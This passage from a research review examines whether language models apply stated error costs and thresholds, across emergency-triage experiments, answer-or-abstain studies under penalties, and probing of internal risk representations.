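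In every free-text miss, two LLM judges scored the advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". For DKA without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. About 60% of all free-text answers were conditional in this way. Such advice can be optimal, because under Pauker and Kassirer's rule for testing before treatment, a test is the best choice for a range of probabilities, but a four-letter scale has no option for it. However, each format produced new responses, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

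Free text doesn't always look worse than forced choice. In an earlier experiment with its own asthma scenario, the same group found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 forced choices. The group concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but withdrew this as a general claim after the larger experiment.

They also dispute the asthma label. A physician who audited their results did not think a patient who could still speak in full sentences had to go to the emergency department, but Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay. If the auditor is right, 28 of the 33 misses should not count as misses. The two sides could agree on the probability that the patient will deteriorate and differ only over how much risk justifies a hospital visit, which is a disagreement about the cost ratio.

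Not every medical chatbot tends to under-triage. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that a tool for physicians tended to over-triage.

### How much of the gap a threshold can explain

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked whether ChatGPT Health had failed to recognise emergencies or had weighed the errors badly. The team included three of the four researchers behind the diagnosis experiments. Their main comparison excludes vignettes for which going to the emergency department and seeing a doctor within two days were both acceptable, leaving 576 case variants, including 64 emergencies.

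The team tested six models at three reasoning levels, or 18 configurations. As in the diagnosis experiments, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care separately from the decision, which here was yes or no. They used GPT-5-mini in place of the tested version of ChatGPT Health, which was no longer available.

With high reasoning, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were very good at ranking emergencies above other patients, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.95 to 0.99. If a model's estimates didn't reflect the danger of DKA or a severe asthma attack, those patients would get low probabilities and the area would be much smaller. GPT-5-mini's estimates therefore contain most of the medical knowledge needed here, yet the product built on the model caught only 48% of the emergencies. The team attributes much of this shortfall to an implicit preference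 against unnecessary referrals, which amounts to a high threshold.

But ChatGPT Health also wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients, which limits how many of its missed emergencies a high threshold can explain. If scores for emergencies and for other patients follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 has a d′ of about 2.3. If that classifier caught only 48% of emergencies solely because its threshold was high, it would wrongly refer about 1% of the other patients. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it would catch about 85% of emergencies, and a classifier with an area of 0.99 would catch about 98%.

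By this estimate, the threshold accounts for between 2 and 15 of the 52 missing percentage points, and the rest have another cause. A 10% false-alarm rate isn't especially strict for these cases, one in nine of which is an emergency. It is about the best rate for a classifier with an area under the curve of 0.95 if a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation is rough because four emergency vignettes are too few to produce a smooth curve. The team's own plot supports the direction of the result, though, since using GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the tool did at the same false-alarm rate.

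The effect of stating the costs also suggests that the threshold was not the only problem. When the team told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold normally increases unnecessary referrals too, so the instruction seems to have brought the model's decisions closer to its own probabilities as well as making it more cautious.

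The team suggests that the tool may not act on any single cost ratio. The tool also had a system prompt and safeguards that OpenAI hasn't published, and it chose among four levels of urgency, while GPT-5-mini answered yes or no. The answer format mattered a lot in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, so the four levels could explain a good part of the remaining gap. The evidence therefore suggests that the problem lies somewhere in the step from estimate to advice, which includes more than the threshold, rather than in missing medical knowledge.

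The high areas need two qualifications. First, sixteen variants of an asthma case that differ mainly in the patient's race, sex and circumstances aren't sixteen independent tests of medical knowledge. Second, the areas with high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94 in another analysis, which used all 960 original variants and 288 additional ones. It counted a case as an emergency if the physicians considered the emergency department at least acceptable, which made 640 of the 1,248 variants emergencies. The unexplained gap was also much smaller in this analysis.

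### Default cost ratios

The team inferred each configuration's default cost ratio as in the diagnosis experiments. The method doesn't require correct labels, so they could use all 1,248 variants. When the prompt stated no priorities, the inferred ratios ranged from moderate to strong weighting of missed emergencies. They differed between model families and between reasoning levels of the same model. An operator who turns on reasoning to get better answers may therefore also change how the model trades off misses against false alarms.

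In the main comparison, every model except GPT-5-mini by default caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. Even a model with the worst of both figures, 94% and 28%, would do less total harm on these cases than ChatGPT Health if missing an emergency is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

These defaults make the threshold explanation for ChatGPT Health harder to accept. If GPT-5-mini also leans towards avoiding misses, the product's supposed preference against referrals must have come from somewhere else. Poor calibration could reconcile the two findings. A model that treats a miss as four times as bad as an unnecessary referral has a threshold of 0.2, but it still misses an emergency if it estimates the probability at 0.15. Most of the models reported poorly calibrated probabilities.

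Differences in miss rates between models can also come from discrimination, the ability to tell urgent cases from less urgent ones. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots answered patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Over-triage across all the questions rose in the same order, from 5.3% to 6.7% to 7.3%. A more cautious threshold would have reduced under-triage but increased over-triage, so ChatGPT-5.5 seems to have been better at telling the cases apart.

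### Following a stated cost ratio

The team then stated the error costs in the prompt, testing seven ratios: equal costs, and one error 5, 10 or 100 times as bad as the other, in each direction. They describe the wording as ordinary language, like guidance from a clinical service, but the prompt they print is more technical. In it, they list the cost of a missed emergency as 10 and of an unnecessary visit as 1, tell the model that it has training in decision analysis, and ask for the decision with the lowest expected cost. The model still has to estimate the probability and calculate the threshold, but it doesn't have to work out that it should minimize expected cost.

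| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Follows the stated ratio | Follows it closely |
| GPT-5-mini | Barely moves | Follows it closely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash | Barely move | Follow it closely |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Move the right way, but too little | Move the right way, but too little |

Claude's lowest setting was low reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what the Claude models do with none.

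GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning kept treating misses as much worse than unnecessary visits, whatever the prompt stated. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of needing emergency care and the prompt makes an unnecessary visit ten times as bad as a miss. Sending the patient has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6.0, while not sending the patient has an expected cost of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A model that keeps its usual low threshold sends the patient anyway. Such a model could look very safe in a test where the prompts ask only for caution, because it would catch most emergencies whether or not the instruction affected its decisions.

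The prompt allowed no text besides the decision, so a model without reasoning had to estimate the probability, derive the threshold and compare the two before writing anything. To test whether deriving the threshold was the obstacle, the team stated it in the prompt, for example by telling the model to say yes if the probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar. Models with reasoning generally applied the threshold they were given, and models without it stayed within a narrow, low range. Their main difficulty must therefore be applying a threshold to their own estimate of the risk. GPT-5.4 managed this with minimal reasoning, so a sufficiently capable model may not need to write out the steps.

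Because the Claude models respond only partially to the stated costs, they could still misclassify patients whose risk lies between the requested threshold and the one the model uses. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* doesn't explain why more reasoning helped the smaller GPT model and the DeepSeek models but didn't remove Claude's shortfall.

Across models and cost ratios, a single fitted threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of decisions. As in the diagnosis experiments, this measures how consistent the decisions were, not whether they followed the stated costs.

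### Whether the response to 100:1 is an artefact

The Claude models fell short most clearly at extreme ratios, including 100:1. The threshold there is 1/101, just under 0.01, and models may rarely output probabilities that low. If a model never outputs a probability below 0.02, it should send everyone at 100:1 and also at 50:1, where the threshold is 0.0196. Its decisions would be the same under both instructions, so the inferred ratio would depend on the assumptions of the statistical fit.

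Rounding causes a similar problem. If a model sends every patient at 0.02 or above and none at 0.01, its threshold is somewhere between those values, and its cost ratio could be anything from 49:1 to 99:1. Not sending a patient at 0.01 is technically an error, but it raises the expected cost only from 0.99 to 1.00. The recovered ratio can therefore fall well below 100:1 even when the model's decisions are close to optimal.

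Some of Claude's apparent weakness at 100:1 could come from this artefact. But the artefact can't explain why the models also fell short at 1:10, where the threshold is 0.909 and a model can easily report probabilities on either side, such as 0.85 or 0.95. It also can't explain why the models without reasoning barely moved, because they stayed within their narrow range even with the stated-threshold prompt, which left out 1:100 and 100:1.

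The same version gives some support to the idea that the artefact partly explains Claude's results, since models with reasoning generally stayed close to the thresholds between 0.09 and 0.91. But comparing thresholds also makes some errors look smaller. A model that acts on 5:1 when told 10:1 is wrong by a factor of two in the ratio but by only 0.076 in the threshold. The team has published the individual probabilities and decisions, so other researchers could count how many patients fall between the requested threshold and the recovered one. If hardly any do, the shortfall has little practical importance.

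### Why models did better here than in the diagnosis experiments

Yamin and colleagues found that stated costs often moved implied ratios too little, too much or in the wrong direction. The triage results are much more favourable, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Diagnosis | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4, Claude 5 |
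| Actions | Yes, no or defer | Yes or no |
| Meaning of yes | The patient is likely to have the condition | The patient should go to the emergency department immediately |
| Measure | Share of the distance covered from default to stated ratio | Recovered ratio beside stated ratio |

The triage models are mostly newer, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that capability helps. Reasoning helped the GPT models in both experiments, but DeepSeek-R1's poor results in diagnosis suggest that reasoning alone isn't enough.

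Letting a model defer as a third action makes its reasoning about error costs harder to diagnose than in triage, where every answer requires choosing which of two errors to risk. A model that can defer has two thresholds to adjust and may rarely make that choice.

The wording may matter even more, because the diagnosis prompt's definition of "yes" can conflict with the stated costs. The question in the triage prompt is what the patient should do, which fits any cost ratio, and the prompt includes an explicit instruction to choose the lowest expected cost.

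The triage measure is also less strict. When a model's default is already near the stated ratio, the diagnosis measure counts a small shift away from that ratio as movement in the wrong direction. On the triage plot, which runs from 1:100 to 100:1, the same result lies close to the line of perfect agreement. But the wide range does show whether a model responds to costs at all, which is hard to see when the stated ratio is close to the default.

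Neither experiment ran the same models on both tasks or changed these features one at a time. The favourable triage results therefore show that current models can apply stated costs to a binary choice when the prompt spells out the objective, but not that the same models would do so with a vaguer request or a third option.

### What written cases leave out

A clinician has already selected the details in the vignettes, such as exactly how many times an asthma patient used an inhaler. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that real patients often don't know which details matter, so a triage system has to notice what is missing and ask. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test conservative for this reason. But follow-up questions could recover the missing details, and a model given a single message can't get answers to them. Both omitted details and follow-up questions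 would change the evidence as well as the threshold, and an experiment that holds the description fixed can't measure the result.

Emergencies also make up a different share of real cases than of test cases. The break-even ratio of 3.2 between ChatGPT Health and a model that catches 94% of emergencies with 28% false alarms applies when one patient in nine has an emergency. If one in a hundred does, the more cautious model is better only when a miss is more than about 39 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half the vignettes required immediate emergency care, which is probably even further from the share among a consumer chatbot's users.

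Physicians' judgements serve as the correct answers because the patients are invented and have no outcomes. Reducing four levels of urgency to two also treats every failure to send an emergency patient to hospital as the same error. Telling that patient to see a doctor tomorrow is presumably less harmful than telling them to stay at home for weeks, but a single cost ratio weights both errors equally.

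Finally, patients make their own decisions after reading the advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people judged how urgently cases needed care before and after using ChatGPT. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The share of emergencies they recognised rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, though this difference could be due to chance, while the share of self-care cases they recognised fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. The trial also tested Ada, a symptom-checking app. When participants started with the wrong answer and Ada gave the right one, they switched to it only 37% of the time.

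## Experiments on answering or abstaining under stated penalties

The triage models had to judge a patient's condition. A model that may decline a question has to judge whether its own answer is correct, which is also a yes-or-no classification. Giving the answer counts as a yes, so giving a wrong answer is a false positive and withholding a right one is a false negative.

### When a model should abstain

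Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. A wrong answer then costs λ, and withholding a right one gives up 1 point. By the same threshold formula as before, a model whose answer has a probability p of being correct should give it only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject a case instead of labelling it.

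With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the model should abstain even though its answer is probably right. At 0.95, the expected score is 0.45, so the model should answer.

Some experiments also change the reward for a correct answer, r, or give the model γ points for abstaining. The threshold is then (λ + γ)/(r + λ).

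### Writing the threshold into the prompt

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this teaches models to guess when they are unsure. They propose penalising errors and stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they first suggested in their preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A benchmark can then test whether a model abstains more when the penalty for errors is higher.

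In their main version, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer when its chance of being correct is above t. This scoring gives the same incentives as a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t), so abstention credits of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 match penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also helped at a penalty of 1, where GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, and never answering would have scored zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but they didn't elicit the models' probabilities separately, so the models could also have had reasonable estimates and applied the threshold badly.

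### Raising the penalty for wrong answers

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that second possibility with a framework called RiskEval. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99, and had each model state its confidence. The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

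The models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty changed. Even at penalties that called for abstaining on most HLE questions, they answered almost all of them. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty does not affect how likely an answer is to be correct.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the rule λ/(1 + λ) to their stated confidence. The table shows results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

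| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score with own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.67, far below the lowest threshold in this range, 0.909, so given that confidence it should have abstained most of the time. Applying the rule improved all ten models' scores. On HLE they still ended below zero, because most of the models were badly overconfident. On GPQA Diamond, where the average covers all penalties, the rule raised scores by between 0.02 and 0.16, and nine of the ten models finished above zero.

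The prompt may explain part of the flatness. It lists the scores and then includes the line "Provide your best answer", which a model could easily read as an instruction to answer rather than abstain. Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This made a negligible difference, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

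In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for the penalty but a different one for the reward. I-CALM is a prompt that asks for a confidence score, announces payoffs and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts, removing the payoffs from this prompt raised the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 76%, so announced payoffs can change behaviour. To see which payoff mattered, they multiplied each one by 100 in turn, using a version of the prompt without the principles. After each abstention they made the model give its best guess, to show whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer.

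| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer only above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

The thresholds in the table follow from the formula above. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when almost certain, but it had no visible effect. Raising the abstention reward had a large effect, but not as large as it should have been. When the reward for abstaining is 40 times the reward for a correct answer, the model should always abstain, yet it still gave 68% of its right answers. It seems to react more to how attractive abstaining sounds than to the expected score.

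In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions. They offered models 4 points for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the correct decision was always to abstain. On the questions each model had reliably solved with the correct option present, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10% of the time, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46% for GPT-4.1-nano.

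When Kim and Jung changed the penalty to 0.5 or 2 for six models, these rates moved by less than two percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the models ignore penalties than it seems. A correct choice earns 4 points, so a model should choose an option if its chance of being right exceeds 0.11, 0.20 or 0.33 under penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively. A model that wrongly believes an option has a 60% chance of being right should therefore choose it under all three. Telling Gemini 3 Flash that there might be no valid option had a larger effect, cutting its wrong choices from 31% to 9%.

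### A high abstention rate without a response to the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that a model can abstain often under a strict rule without following it. Moon, an independent researcher, tested 12 versions of four small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, each at three stages of training. The questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA.

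Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording for the prompt. For a threshold of 0.75, Moon told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and told it that an abstention would score as 75% correct. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line 'Reply with only your answer, or with "I abstain".' At the 0.75 threshold, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

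The table shows abstention rates for some of the models, including three larger ones that Moon ran as a check.

| Model | Without the line: 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With the line: 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
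| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

An average of 93% leaves little room to rise, so a ceiling effect could hide a response in the small models. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room and moved by about three points, so a ceiling can't explain their results. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the extra line raised average abstention from 4% to 54%. A plain request to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer produced 55% abstention, compared with 20% for the 0.75 rule without the extra line.

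Without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, when it should have risen. Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds. A model that declines a question at 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9 if its confidence in its answer stays the same. On average, models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and one model version broke it on 40%. The stated threshold might have changed the models' confidence, or the decisions might have been noisy, but in neither case would the models be following the rule.

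With the extra line, such reversals were much rarer. The flat abstention rate is then almost what a consistent model would produce if it gave nearly all its answers less than an even chance of being right, since it should then abstain at both 0.5 and 0.9. OLMo 3's best guesses on the questions it declined were right about a third of the time, so many of those abstentions were reasonable on average. But there was no sign that, at 0.5, it separated the guesses more likely to be right from the rest.

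#### Supplying the probability

The models might have failed because they had no usable estimate of their own accuracy. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer to a question, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. At either threshold, it should abstain if the probability is 20% and answer if it is 95%.

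Moon scored the models by how much more their decisions shifted in the first kind of case than in the second. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. The measure penalizes gradual responses, so a model with the right thresholds but a soft transition around them could score as low as 0.22, which is still far above the average Moon found.

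This result is harder to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because their own assessment of the answer influenced them about as much as the probability stated in the prompt, so the test doesn't isolate their use of the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and gave only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, with Tulu 3 between 0.30 and 0.51. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did fairly well even with the question present (0.46 and 0.31), but how often they abstained on real questions still hardly changed. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily compare its own confidence with a threshold unprompted.

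### Moon's external threshold and training attempts

Moon then used a simple rule, instead of the models, to decide whether to answer or abstain. Each model gave its best answer. In a fresh chat, Moon asked the model whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability of the option "True". Moon used questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimate of how often such answers are right. The rule released the answer if the estimate was above the threshold.

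This external rule answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. When the models decided for themselves with the abstention line, they answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. At 0.5, the external rule scored 0.067 points per question higher than the models' own decisions, a clear gain in all 12 versions. At 0.75, the difference was too small to show which was better, and at 0.9 both policies scored close to what never answering would score.

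The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When Moon made the external rule answer as few questions as the models did, its choices weren't clearly more accurate than theirs. In the report's terms, the models' main fault was their threshold, not their discrimination.

The external rule must be fitted on labelled questions that resemble the ones it will be used on. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the rule answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than never answering, and 0.071 below the models' own decisions. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, but it still beat the models' decisions at a threshold of 0.5. A raw score that corresponds to 75% accuracy on one set of questions can correspond to much lower accuracy on another, for roughly the same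 reason that a probability from a balanced test set is misleading on data where positives are rare.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the threshold. The training examples stated the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The target was an answer when the model's estimated accuracy was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. A model that had learned the rule would answer more often at lower thresholds, but the trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, 1% at 0.75, and only 17% at 0.3, which wasn't in the training examples. Almost all the examples at 0.9 had "I don't know" as the target, so they provided little training signal.

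Training on four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question at a higher threshold after declining it at a lower one. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, which mainly checked whether it matched the training rule at unseen thresholds. Moon rightly notes that a model could fail this test and still be following the stated threshold. More worryingly, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made both trained models answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

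A second approach trained OLMo 3 to state better confidence. In two of three runs, the model learned to say 29% for practically everything. On Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of training went better, and at the unseen threshold of 0.75 both beat never answering. So Moon's negative results on training may say more about one model and one training recipe than about training in general. (Reinforcement learning with stated penalties is a separate line of work.)

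### Experiments where stated stakes had more effect

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models respond to a stated confidence threshold. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The prompt told them to rate their confidence silently, give their answer if that confidence was above a stated percentage, and otherwise output 5 to ask an all-knowing adviser. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

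Abstention rose with the threshold, and GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues had measured beforehand without an option to abstain. But GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold as stated. According to their fitted model, when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of 46%, where it should have answered every time. The shift from answering to abstaining was also very gradual. The fit implies that at 80% confidence, GPT-4o would abstain about 30% of the time at a threshold of 20% and about 75% of the time at a threshold of 80%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%.

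The models differed in how they weighed their confidence against the threshold. A 10-point rise in confidence should make up for a 10-point rise in the threshold. It made up for 18 points in GPT-4o, 15 in Qwen, 10.5 in DeepSeek and 6.6 in Gemma. At first, Gemma abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows only that some wording works, not that a typical one does.

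*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found that models used stated stakes much better when deciding whether to gamble didn't also involve answering a question. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. In the most extreme condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers posed the same gamble as a choice between boxes, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

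Wu and colleagues then split the task into three queries. They asked first for an answer, next for the chance that it was correct, and last for a decision on whether to answer or refuse, given that chance and the payoffs. The table shows average scores per GPQA question when a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8, and a refusal scored 0.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Average of six models | DeepSeek-R1 |
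|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned | −3.34 | −3.66 | −1.68 |
| Stakes stated | −3.21 | −3.47 | −1.41 |
| Three steps in one query | −3.29 | −3.43 | −1.68 |
| Three separate queries | −0.05 | −1.31 | −0.23 |

Neither stating the stakes nor listing the three steps in a single query helped much. Putting the steps in separate queries improved results substantially, even for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, partly because the models then calculated expected values much more often. Without that calculation, a model can also be too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, a model that was 95% confident declined to answer because a loss of 8 points seemed to outweigh a gain of 1, although the expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

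Even with separate queries, all the GPQA scores in the table are below zero. When the penalty for wrong answers was small, separating the queries made scores slightly worse, because the models still refused some questions on which even a random guess would have raised the expected score.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Moon tested small models, and Kalai and colleagues tested frontier models, with the same wording on similar factual questions. The frontier models abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.75, but none of the four small models Moon tested on these questions detectably did. In three of the model families Moon tried, the larger model also made better use of a supplied probability.

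But size can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's V3 models are very large, and they adjusted to the threshold in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment but barely changed their behavior in RiskEval. The two experiments used different versions of V3, but their prompts differed much more. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and had the model abstain by asking for help. Wang and colleagues stated only a penalty, so the model had to work out the threshold itself, and their prompt asked for its best answer.

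GPT-5-mini did not respond to the penalty in RiskEval or in Zong and colleagues' test, but it did respond to a reward for abstaining. Across these studies, larger penalties for wrong answers have had little effect, while stating a threshold or making abstention more attractive has had more, at least in capable models. Similarly, in the diagnosis experiments, models more easily adjusted how readily they deferred than which error they avoided.

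This account is incomplete, because Moon's prompt also stated the threshold and mentioned a reward, yet the small models responded to neither. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns anything, not to how much it earns. That would fit the small models' behavior, but GPT-5 mini did abstain more when the reward rose from 0.4 to 40, perhaps because the change was so large.

Asking for the decision separately helps because it simplifies the task. In a single reply, a model has to find an answer, judge it and weigh the penalties, and it may answer out of habit. A separate query gives it a finished answer and a confidence score. Wu and colleagues' models were also somewhat more accurate and usually better calibrated with separate queries, so not all of the gain came from weighing the penalties better.

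There is little evidence on recent models. No published tests seem to vary the stakes of abstaining for models released in the second half of 2026. Kim and Jung tested Claude Sonnet 5, but with only one penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested models from 2025, and most of the models in RiskEval are also from that year.

### From a model's own answers to outside content

Deciding whether to flag a post or refer a patient uses the same arithmetic as deciding whether to answer. Models should therefore also have difficulty comparing a probability with a threshold when they classify, as several models without reasoning did in the triage experiment. They should also be sensitive to wording, and applying an external threshold from one set of cases to another should again be risky.

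The reluctance to abstain probably carries over less to classification. Users and benchmarks mostly reward models for answering, so declining goes against a strong habit. For a model that moderates content, "violation" and "no violation" are both ordinary answers. It may be biased towards one of them, but not because of this habit. The closest parallel to abstaining is a third option, such as sending a post to a human reviewer.

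The probabilities also differ, because a model judging its own answer has to estimate the limits of its knowledge. Its answer may also change whenever the prompt does, and Moon found that comparisons between decisions and confidence depended heavily on how the analysis treated these changes in the answer. In classification, the post or patient description stays the same when the stated costs change, so it is easier to tell whether the costs alone changed the decision.

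GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything in RiskEval whatever the penalty, but with high reasoning it followed the stated cost ratios closely in triage. Only the triage prompt spelled out the objective. An abstention rate that doesn't change with the penalty is therefore poor evidence that a model can't apply error costs to outside content. Good behaviour in triage also doesn't guarantee that the same model will abstain when its own answer is doubtful.

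## What models represent internally about risk and cost

When a model's decisions don't change with the stated costs, its answers alone can't show why. The model may not represent which error is worse, or it may represent this without using it to answer. Researchers can investigate which explanation applies in open-weight models, because they can record and alter the internal computations.

### Probes and steering

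A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The model's next token depends on the activations at the last position, which can contain information from everything earlier in the prompt.

A linear probe is a simple rule for recovering information from a model's activations. To test whether the activations show which error the prompt treats as worse, a researcher can average them over prompts where misses are worse and subtract the average over prompts where false alarms are worse. The difference is a direction, and the position of new activations along it gives a score. If the scores separate new prompts of the two kinds, the information can be read from the activations, though the model may not use it.

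Activation steering tests whether a direction influences the model's answers. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. If this changes the answers more than adding a random vector of the same length does, the direction affects the model's decisions.

### Readable risk and readable costs

Liu and colleagues studied how models classify diabetes risk, using a probe and the models' answers. They took 768 records from a public dataset of women aged 21 and over. Each record had eight measurements, such as age, glucose and body mass index. They tested two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 32B) and two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B), all from 2024. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, in which the two errors were equally bad or either one was 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as bad as the other. The models had to answer HIGH or LOW in one word, so they couldn't reason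 in writing.

The probes predicted which women had diabetes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as standard statistical classifiers. Stating the error costs barely changed this, which is correct because those costs don't affect whether a woman has diabetes.

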